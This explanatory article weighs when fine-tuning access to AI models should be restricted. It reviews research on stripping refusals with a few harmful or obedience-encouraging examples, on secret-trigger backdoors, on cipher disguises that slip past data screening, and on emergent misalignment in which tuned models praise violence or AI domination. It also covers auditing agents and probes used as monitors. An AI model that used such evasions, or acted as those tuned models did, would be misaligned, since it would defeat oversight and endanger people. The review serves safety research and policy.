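# Capability thresholds for restricting access to AI model fine-tuning

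## How fine-tuning works and why access to it is a safety question

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on new examples or rewards. Businesses and researchers use it to fit a general model to a narrower job. It can also weaken or remove the safety behaviour that the developer trained into the model, including its refusals to help with weapons or crime. Many leading developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or less access. The question for fine-tuning is how capable a model must be before the public should no longer be able to retrain it, either through the developer's service or by downloading the model.

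### From pretraining to refusal

A language model is a network of simple processing units. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

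The product, called a base model, contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. It may not follow instructions, and it has no built-in tendency to avoid harmful text. Developers correct both faults in post-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a typical sequence, taken from a family of models whose makers publish their training data. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions by training it on pairs of prompts and good responses, with the same next-token objective as pretraining. The second is preference training, in which the developer supplies a better and a worse response to each prompt and the algorithm makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. The last is reinforcement learning, in which a rule-based checker rewards correct answers to problems such as mathematics exercises.

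Developers train models to refuse harmful requests with much the same tools. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, lists the common methods. Developers add example refusals to the supervised data, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb. They also reward the responses that human raters prefer, or have another AI system grade responses against written principles.

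A model's refusals depend on the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so there is no separate component that the developer could lock before handing the model over. A customer who fine-tunes the model continues from where the developer's post-training ended, using the same methods to adjust the same weights, but towards goals the customer has chosen.

### Methods of fine-tuning

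Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method for a customer. The customer writes or collects examples of prompts with the desired responses, and training makes similar responses more likely. This takes far less data than pretraining. In its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI sets a minimum of 10 examples, recommends starting with 50, and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Typical uses include classification, nuanced translation, and writing in a fixed format. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* describes a telecommunications business that adapted a small Claude model to summarise customer calls and list follow-up actions. The business reported a 73% increase in positive feedback on its agents' responses.

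Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. An engineer can use less by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter. Suppose one layer of the model contains a grid of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. The adapter consists of two thin grids, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, and the layer computes with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. Because *r* is small, the adapter has far fewer numbers to train. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and an *r* of 8, it has about 65,000, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. The approach works with both supervised examples and rewards. One ordinary use is to keep a single copy of a downloaded model and switch between adapters, such as one for legal drafting and another for medical notes.

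Reinforcement fine-tuning suits tasks where it is easier to mark an answer than to write a perfect one. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the customer supplies questions and a grader, which is a program or a second model that gives each answer a numerical score. The training system samples several answers to each question from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In OpenAI's example, a model learns to answer questionnaires about a fictional company's security policy. Half the score depends on choosing the right label (yes, no or needs review) and half on the quality of the explanation. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* describes uses such as assigning diagnostic codes to medical records, analysing tax questions and finding passages that support a legal claim.

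The reinforcement method can make a model dependable at a task it already sometimes succeeds at, but not at one where it never succeeds, and this limit bears directly on safety. A model that never succeeds gives the grader nothing to reward, so OpenAI tells customers to choose tasks at which the model already succeeds some of the time.

### What each kind of access leaves in place

People who chat with a model, or build products on it through a programming interface, send it text and receive text back. The developer keeps the weights on its own machines and adds safeguards such as input and output filters, monitoring for misuse, and account bans. The model's training to refuse some requests stays in place, although users sometimes find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get past it.

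Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change a model's weights without receiving them. The customer uploads data, and the host trains a modified copy on its machines and gives the customer an identifier for calling that copy. Cloud companies also sell this kind of service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has offered fine-tuning of Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

The arrangement gives the host several chances to intervene. OpenAI automatically screens the training data when a reinforcement job starts. After training, it tests the new model in 13 categories of harm, including hate, self-harm and instructions for illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. The published list has no separate category for biological weapons or cyberattacks, the dangers that capability thresholds mostly address. A host can also withdraw a tuned model later. OpenAI's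 retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI is also retiring the fine-tuning service itself, and in May 2026 closed it to organisations that had never used it.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot undo a release as it can with a hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but the user decides whether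 to run them.

| Safeguard | Chatting with a model | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Remain, though jailbreaks can get past them | Customer's training may weaken or remove them | User can remove them |
| Screening of training data | Not needed, since the user trains nothing | Host can screen the data and test the result | None |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Host runs them | Host can keep running them | User can leave them out |
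| Monitoring | Host can monitor use | Host can monitor training and use | None on private copies |
| Power to withdraw the model | Yes | Yes | No, for copies already downloaded |

The entries for hosted fine-tuning describe what a host can do, and a careless host may do little of it. The losses in the last column also need qualification. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer loses its controls over the downloaded copy but keeps them over any version it hosts itself. Websites that distribute models can take down harmful versions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, observes that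 running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. This limits fine-tuning these models to well-resourced actors, but once one of them shares an altered version, many others can use it without doing any training.

### Capability and propensity

Researchers who measure AI systems distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines informally as what the system tends to do. How often a model complies with harmful requests is a propensity in this sense, and it implies nothing about the model's inner intentions. Capability and propensity are easy to confuse in testing because both affect the score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, and found that systems with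 similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differed. Refusal was not among the four, but it creates the same difficulty, because a model that scores badly on questions about dangerous pathogens may lack the knowledge or may have it and decline to give it.

The difference matters because safety training seems to act mainly on propensity. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that current methods change a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying abilities, and that a few dozen harmful examples have sometimes been enough to undo them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely alters them. If refusal training is such a wrapper, a model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure still has the knowledge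 to do so, and further training may bring it out.

If fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, those refusals offer little protection against anyone with fine-tuning access. The safety of granting that access then depends on the model's capability and on safeguards outside the model. A host may reasonably offer fine-tuning of a fairly dangerous model if its screening and filters are good enough. A developer that publishes weights can't rely on such safeguards, so safety depends on what the model is capable of and on whatever defences society has against the harm in question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly holds that a worst-case assessment of open-weight models has to examine the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning.

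This inference would fail if developers could build refusals that survive retraining, or if removing refusals reliably damaged the dangerous abilities too. It also needs qualifying, because fine-tuning can add specialised knowledge as well as uncover what is already there. The relevant capability is therefore what a determined user could reach with further training, which may exceed what the developer measured in the model as released.

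A dangerous capability also does not cause harm on its own. An attacker still needs materials and practical skill, and might get equivalent help from a textbook or an older model. The concept of marginal risk therefore covers only the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in risk.

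Withholding fine-tuning from everyone would lose its benefits. Open weights let people adapt models to minority languages that large companies neglect, study the models closely, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. For models too weak to be dangerous, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. A rule for restricting access therefore has to distinguish these models from those capable enough to be dangerous.

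### Three kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the main candidates for such a rule. A capability threshold is a set of specific abilities that would make a model an unacceptable risk to society without safeguards. The Forum's example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computation used in training. A risk threshold is a limit on estimated harm, usually stated as a probability and a severity, such as a given chance of a given number of deaths.

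Compute is by far the easiest of these to measure, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and many large models are harmless, so the Forum recommends compute thresholds at most as a first filter. They are especially poorly suited to fine-tuning, because training on a few hundred well-chosen examples adds almost nothing to a model's total compute but may change what it will do for a user.

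Risk thresholds come closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have long records of accidents and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither, so any estimate of the chance that a particular model will contribute to a catastrophe rests heavily on judgement.

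Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, and by February 2025 they were the most common kind in developers' safety frameworks. Developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk. But these tests leave out the setting in which people will use the model, so crossing a threshold does not usually settle whether to restrict access. As the Frontier Model Forum describes the practice, a developer whose model crosses a threshold must apply safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

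The kind of access matters again at that second step. The condition "if nobody took measures against it" is hypothetical for a hosted model, because the host can take measures, but it comes close to describing the actual situation of an open-weight model after release. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set the capability levels that trigger action lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because restricted access and working safeguards can reduce the risk from a hosted model. Their argument doesn't establish how much lower. That depends on how easily refusals can be removed, how well a host can screen for misuse, and how much a given ability helps someone who means harm.

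## Experiments on what fine-tuning does to safety training

In an influential early experiment, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how well the refusals of Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo survived further training. Meta had recently released the weights of its Llama-2 models, and OpenAI had just begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models are long out of date, but many later studies use the same method of testing a model's refusals, fine-tuning it on a small dataset, and testing it again.

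The researchers wrote 330 harmful test requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the developers' policies prohibited, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful requests with compliant answers raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. The smallest Llama-2 chat model, with 7 billion weights, went from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and to 80.3% with 50. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

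OpenAI's screening did not stop these training jobs. Better screening might have, since GPT-4 gave all 100 examples in the largest harmful dataset the worst possible score. But the researchers also wrote 10 examples that encouraged obedience and contained nothing openly harmful. Neither GPT-4 nor any moderation tool they tried flagged these, yet after training on them, the harmfulness rate rose from zero to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and reached as high as 72.1% for Llama-2. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers had trained to misbehave only in response to a secret trigger, had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on ordinary prompts and 63.3% with the trigger.

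Harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on one popular collection of everyday instructions, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on another. Llama-2's rose from under 1% to 16.1% and 12.1%, respectively. A business could therefore weaken a model's refusals without meaning to, and a host that checked only for harmful training data would not notice.

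The percentages themselves do not carry over to current models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own tests, confirmed that purely harmless examples can still compromise safety training. In those tests, the success of attacks varied greatly between models and did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

### Why so little training is enough

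The leading explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. Let *x* be a harmful request and *h* a harmful answer whose first token is *h*₁. The probability that the model produces the whole answer is

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

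Safety training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor, teaching the model to open with "I cannot" instead of "Sure". The second factor may stay as high as it was in the base model. If so, further training can undo the safety training by restoring only a few opening words.

Several of their results fit this account. The Llama-2 chat model opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety training, begin with a refusal phrase, its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, so a few opening words were enough to produce most of the apparent safety. They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the chat model with its base model at each position in a harmful answer. For two sets of next-token probabilities *p* and *q*, this is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*)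 over all possible tokens, which is zero when the two are identical. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the early tokens most. It raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers changed the training procedure to strongly resist changes to the model's first five tokens and only weakly resist changes to later ones. Training on the same harmful data then produced a harmfulness rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. Weak resistance at every position gave 86.2%, so the reduction came mostly from protecting the opening tokens. Only a host could impose this procedure on users.

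Ordinary safety training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

Shallowness cannot be the whole explanation, though. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama-2 to recover from harmful openings. Forcing the first five tokens of a harmful answer worked 42.1% of the time on the original model but only 2.8% of the time on the retrained one. Yet fine-tuning on harmful examples still raised the retrained model's harmfulness rate to 55.2%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another way to deepen safety training, which suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. This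 made the models more resistant to forced openings, but the Llama-2 experiment suggests that such resistance may not protect a model against fine-tuning.

The shallow account also describes what a model writes, and the model's internal processing may differ. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish harmful from harmless content using the model's internal state at special markers inserted into an answer, and that the distinction became clearer as the answer went on. The information needed to refuse was present deep into the answer, even if the model did not act on it.

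Qi and colleagues offer only a hypothesis for why harmless data causes damage. Chat models learn to begin helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while most training data for specific tasks goes straight to the answer. Correcting that habit causes large changes at the start of responses, which may disturb the refusals as a side effect. Consistent with this, the damage appeared early when they trained Llama-2 to summarise conversations. Its harmfulness rate reached 22.1% after 10 updates and only 25.5% after more than 600. In a separate comparison, starting the training more gently kept the rate at 3.8% instead of 23.4% with no loss of performance on the task, but it didn't help against harmful examples. Google's Gemma model barely changed when trained on the same harmless data. Some accidental damage therefore seems avoidable, but deliberate removal of refusals is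 harder to prevent.

### Dangerous ability in larger models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured how much models of different sizes could do once their refusals were removed (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). They tested two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

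They measured compliance and accuracy separately. Compliance was the share of dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that a model answered instead of refusing. Accuracy was its score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, with questions innocuous enough that models rarely refuse them. They multiplied the two to get a score for "effective dangerous capabilities", and defined the safety gap as the difference between the scores with and without safeguards. The table gives the biology results for Llama-3 before and after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, with scores calculated from the published rates.

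| Llama-3 model | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Accuracy hardly changed when a model lost its refusals, which is direct evidence that safety training in these models affected propensity and left capability in place. Tests of the released versions would therefore have been badly misleading, since scores before fine-tuning stayed low at almost every model size while scores after fine-tuning doubled.

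Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. This is broadly right, but growing knowledge is not the only possible cause. Among the Llama models, part of the rise came from higher compliance after fine-tuning. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the biology requests as released, so there was little safety training to remove, while the largest complied with 21%. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion Qwen models, the gap grew from about 0.41 to 0.60, but the score after fine-tuning rose only from about 0.74 to 0.77, so most of the widening came from better refusals in the larger model. The score after fine-tuning is more useful for decisions about access, because the gap partly measures how well the developer trained the refusals that an attacker will remove.

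The study also supports the earlier finding about harmless data. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, raised its compliance with biology requests from 0% to 86%. Training on the 51 harmful examples raised it less.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also edit them directly, without any training. When Dombrowski and colleagues did this, compliance with the biology requests rose to 98% or more in every edited model with at least 7 billion weights, although they could not produce a good edited version of the 405-billion-weight model. Withholding fine-tuning tools while publishing the weights would therefore achieve little.

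### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers innocent questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect, which they named emergent misalignment, in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without any warning about them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. These answers included recommendations of violence, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

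The effect was stronger in more capable models, with a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker recent models. Betley and colleagues cite another group's work, which found that the rate similarly rose with model size in the Qwen and Llama families, though not in Gemma, and reached up to 40% after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) repeated the training on these three kinds of advice, tested the models with 168 questions outside the training subject, and found rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%.

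This problem differs from the removal of refusals. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did comply, but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. That misbehaviour was also absent in models trained on the same insecure code with examples in which the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The effect is therefore of little use to someone who wants help with a weapon. It is a greater concern for businesses that fine-tune a model on flawed data, and for the people who then use it.

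*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on bad advice caused about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse as in the ordinary version. Shallow safety training therefore does not explain emergent misalignment. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, which gave the model no harmful text to imitate.

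Wang and colleagues propose that models learn many characters from their pretraining text, and that training on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

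Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question lay from the training examples in the original model's internal activity. Questions that lay further away tended to get less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that they only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as presenting medical advice as computer code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment varied across questions and that the original model's internal activity helped predict where it would appear.

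The two accounts may be partly compatible. The steering experiments give good evidence that persona features can cause bad behaviour, while the distance results are evidence against a single switch to an evil character. If one feature caused every case, a host could check each customer's model for it. But Li and colleagues found that the internal direction associated with misalignment differed between datasets, and that suppressing the direction from one misaligned model made another worse. A detector built on one kind of bad data could therefore miss misalignment caused by other kinds.

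It is uncertain how stable the effect is. Wang and colleagues reversed it with about 200 good examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) at first saw an even faster recovery in one Qwen model, but this recovery largely disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. Low rates of misalignment are also hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports misalignment in 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers after training on two sets of odd but harmless preferences. An earlier experiment with insecure code produced 4.0%.

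### Compliance and useful help

Most of these experiments measure which requests a model will answer, but the answers may still be wrong, vague or no better than a web search. In the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, GPT-4 judged whether answers broke the developers' usage policies, but did not check whether the instructions would work. Many of the uses those policies prohibit, such as fraud and political campaigning, also have little to do with the catastrophic harms that capability thresholds address.

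The Safety Gap Toolkit comes closer because it includes a test of knowledge, but it measures knowledge and compliance on different questions and then multiplies the two scores. Unless a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the multiple-choice test, the product does not equal the share of dangerous requests it answers correctly. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their score may overestimate the danger for this reason. A model with no knowledge can also score above zero. With four options per question, a model that always complied and guessed at random would score 0.25, not far below the 0.33 of the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores can be used to rank models but not to identify the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

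Fine-tuning can also make answers worse in ways that a multiple-choice test misses. On harmless trivia questions, the quality score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 93% to 70% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Damage this large would give some protection against misuse, but that protection is weakest in the most capable models, since the 405-billion-parameter model lost only five percentage points. The direct edit to the weights caused almost no loss in the models where it worked.

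A better test would put realistic dangerous requests to the altered model and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such public benchmark and warned that publishing one could be a security risk. Developers can run these tests in private, as OpenAI did after removing the refusals from one of its models. But only trials with people can measure whether the person asking could carry out the instructions in a correct answer.

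## Experiments and theory on making fine-tuning safe

Good enough safeguards would make a restriction on fine-tuning unnecessary, even for a dangerously capable model. A company that hosts fine-tuning would have to catch harmful training jobs or block harmful output from the resulting models. A developer that publishes weights would need safeguards that still work after whatever training a user chooses.

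### Screening the training data

A host can first intervene when a customer uploads a dataset. It usually screens the data with a classifier, a small model that scores each example for categories of harm such as violence or crime. The host rejects the dataset if the classifier flags too much of it.

This works best against people who make no effort to hide what they are doing. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) studied data in which an attacker disguises harmful content as text that looks innocent or meaningless. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights using seven different disguises, and other copies on ordinary tasks such as answering questions about proteins. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.2% of the harmful requests under one disguise and none under the other six. A much more capable language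 model, told to look for hidden messages, caught nearly all of them under five disguises but only 80.7% and 45.8% under the other two.

In published tests, researchers have repeatedly got harmful training data past the screening of commercial fine-tuning services. Better classifiers would stop some of these attempts, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that any defence that judges examples one at a time has a limit that better classifiers cannot remove.

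Suppose a screen scores each training example for suspicion and flags any that score above a set limit. An attacker who uses only examples that an honest customer might have submitted will get much the same scores as that customer. Lowering the limit would then turn away honest customers about as often as attackers. Davies and colleagues showed that such datasets exist. Theirs conveyed dangerous knowledge, although each training example and each later exchange with the model was harmless when read alone. The harm came from the pattern across examples, which a screen that scores examples one at a time does not check.

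### How harmless data can change the effect of harmful data

The effect of an example can also depend on the other data in the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) with a harmless trait, answering in German. They told a small open-weight model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none of which contained any German. Every request for these lists mentioned the same user name. A fresh copy of the model trained on the lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction. With this addition, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained that user name, and never otherwise.

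Longer training does not explain the result. The model never answered in German after the same number of updates on the original lists alone. When it was trained on 20 times as many of those lists, at most 4.0% of its answers were in German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added data removes an ambiguity. In the original lists, the special name and the number task always occur together, so training could associate German with either. It tends to choose the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The added lists contain the task without the hidden trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation is

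*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*)).

*P* is the number of examples that carry the trait, *N* is the number of clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the other one, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* represents how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and *c* how strongly it resists linking the trait to the name. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 trait examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. The formula reproduces the broad pattern of the results, but it does not explain why a very large number of trait examples was sometimes enough without clean data.

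The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on assessments, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. When they later gave the model that instruction with unrelated questions, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four fifths of the training examples with clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%. A host that tested the suspicious examples by training a model on them alone would have found them nearly harmless.

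Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, with about 4 billion and 8 billion weights, using data they had constructed for the purpose. A misalignment rate of 15.7% is also of little use to someone who wants dependable help with a weapon. The finding is mainly evidence against certifying training data piece by piece. To learn what a dataset will do, a host has to train a model on all of it and examine the result.

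### Adding safety examples

A host can also mix its own examples of refusals and safe answers into the customer's training data. The host does not need to know which customers are malicious to do this, and the added examples may repair accidental damage, as good examples reversed emergent misalignment in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent this way. Dubiński and others, cited by Clarke and colleagues, studied several remedies for emergent misalignment, including mixing in benign data and further training on helpful and harmless answers. The remedies suppressed the misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. Adding safety examples could therefore improve a model's test results more than its safety.

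Another concern is that a host's safety examples could in principle teach a model when to show a trait, as the added clean data did in the experiments on number lists. The risk is probably small with general-purpose examples. When Clarke and colleagues replaced their clean data with a popular collection of everyday instructions, the German answers disappeared, and in the cheating experiment the misalignment rate was 9.7% instead of 15.7%.

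### Auditing the finished model

A host that tests the finished model with a standard set of harmful requests will miss misbehaviour that appears only in response to a code or, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a secret trigger. *CANARY* (2026) adds that when harmful examples make up only 1% to 5% of the training data, their effect may not show in the model's answers at all. It proposes looking for the effect in the model's internal activity.

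Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent to audit fine-tuning jobs. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had written in 2023. It could also adapt those requests to what it found in the data. For instance, if the data seemed to teach a code, the agent could learn the code, ask a harmful question in it and decode the answer. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10.

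The researchers tested the auditor on five harmless models and on eight that they had fine-tuned with published attacks. Content moderation of the training data could not detect any of these attacks. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often it flagged the malicious models when the cut-off score was set to allow different rates of false alarms.

| Tools available to the auditor | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
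|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a lead auditor reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| All tools except running code | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The main result, 56.2% detection with 1% false alarms, is less precise than it looks. The five harmless models received 100 audits in total, so a 1% rate allows only one false alarm. Letting the auditor run code raised detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at the 1% false-alarm rate but barely changed it at the 5% rate, which suggests that the scores of one or two harmless audits account for most of the difference. Egler and colleagues also chose the cut-off using the same audits they used to measure performance, so a host might do worse with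 new customers. Some of the false alarms did have a basis. For example, a harmless model trained on a little-used language had become somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests.

If these rates held in practice, the auditor would still be useful to a host. If 10 of every 10,000 training jobs were malicious, it would catch about six of them and raise about 100 false alarms, few enough for staff to review. The other four would get through. An attacker who could return under a new name after each failure would have an 82% chance of succeeding within three attempts, if the attempts were independent. Auditing is therefore much more useful when combined with vetted access, which makes it hard to return under a new name.

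Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind current models, and a stronger auditor would probably find more. Egler and colleagues already saw an improvement on codes, which had defeated earlier safety tests. Their attempts to distract the auditor failed, but they expect a sophisticated attacker might succeed, for instance by writing training data to mislead it.

### Monitoring the model in use

An attacker who has removed a hosted model's refusals still has to get each harmful request and answer past the host's monitoring.

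Youstra and colleagues compared several kinds of monitor. A separate language model, like the one that missed many harmful requests under two of the disguises, is outside the customer's control but may be unable to decode a disguise that the tuned model has learned. The tuned model can decode the disguise, and when prompted to judge the requests itself, it caught at least 87.4% of the harmful ones under every disguise. But the customer trained that model and could have trained it to approve harmful requests.

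Their preferred monitor is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the tuned model's internal activity as it processes a request. They trained one probe on activity from many differently tuned copies of the model, including copies that had learned four of the seven disguises. It caught 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the requests under the three disguises it had not seen. The probe seems to respond to something about harmful content that remains after fine-tuning and does not depend on the disguise. The probe also takes very little computation.

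Youstra and colleagues describe the probe's false-alarm rate only as low to moderate, which matters to a host that handles millions of legitimate requests. They did not test the probe against attackers who designed their data to fool it, or against the kind of dataset that Davies and colleagues constructed. More capable models may also be harder to monitor. As models grew, the gap between their abilities in plain text and in disguised text narrowed, so disguises are likely to work best in the models that capability thresholds are meant to cover.

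### Training open models to resist tampering

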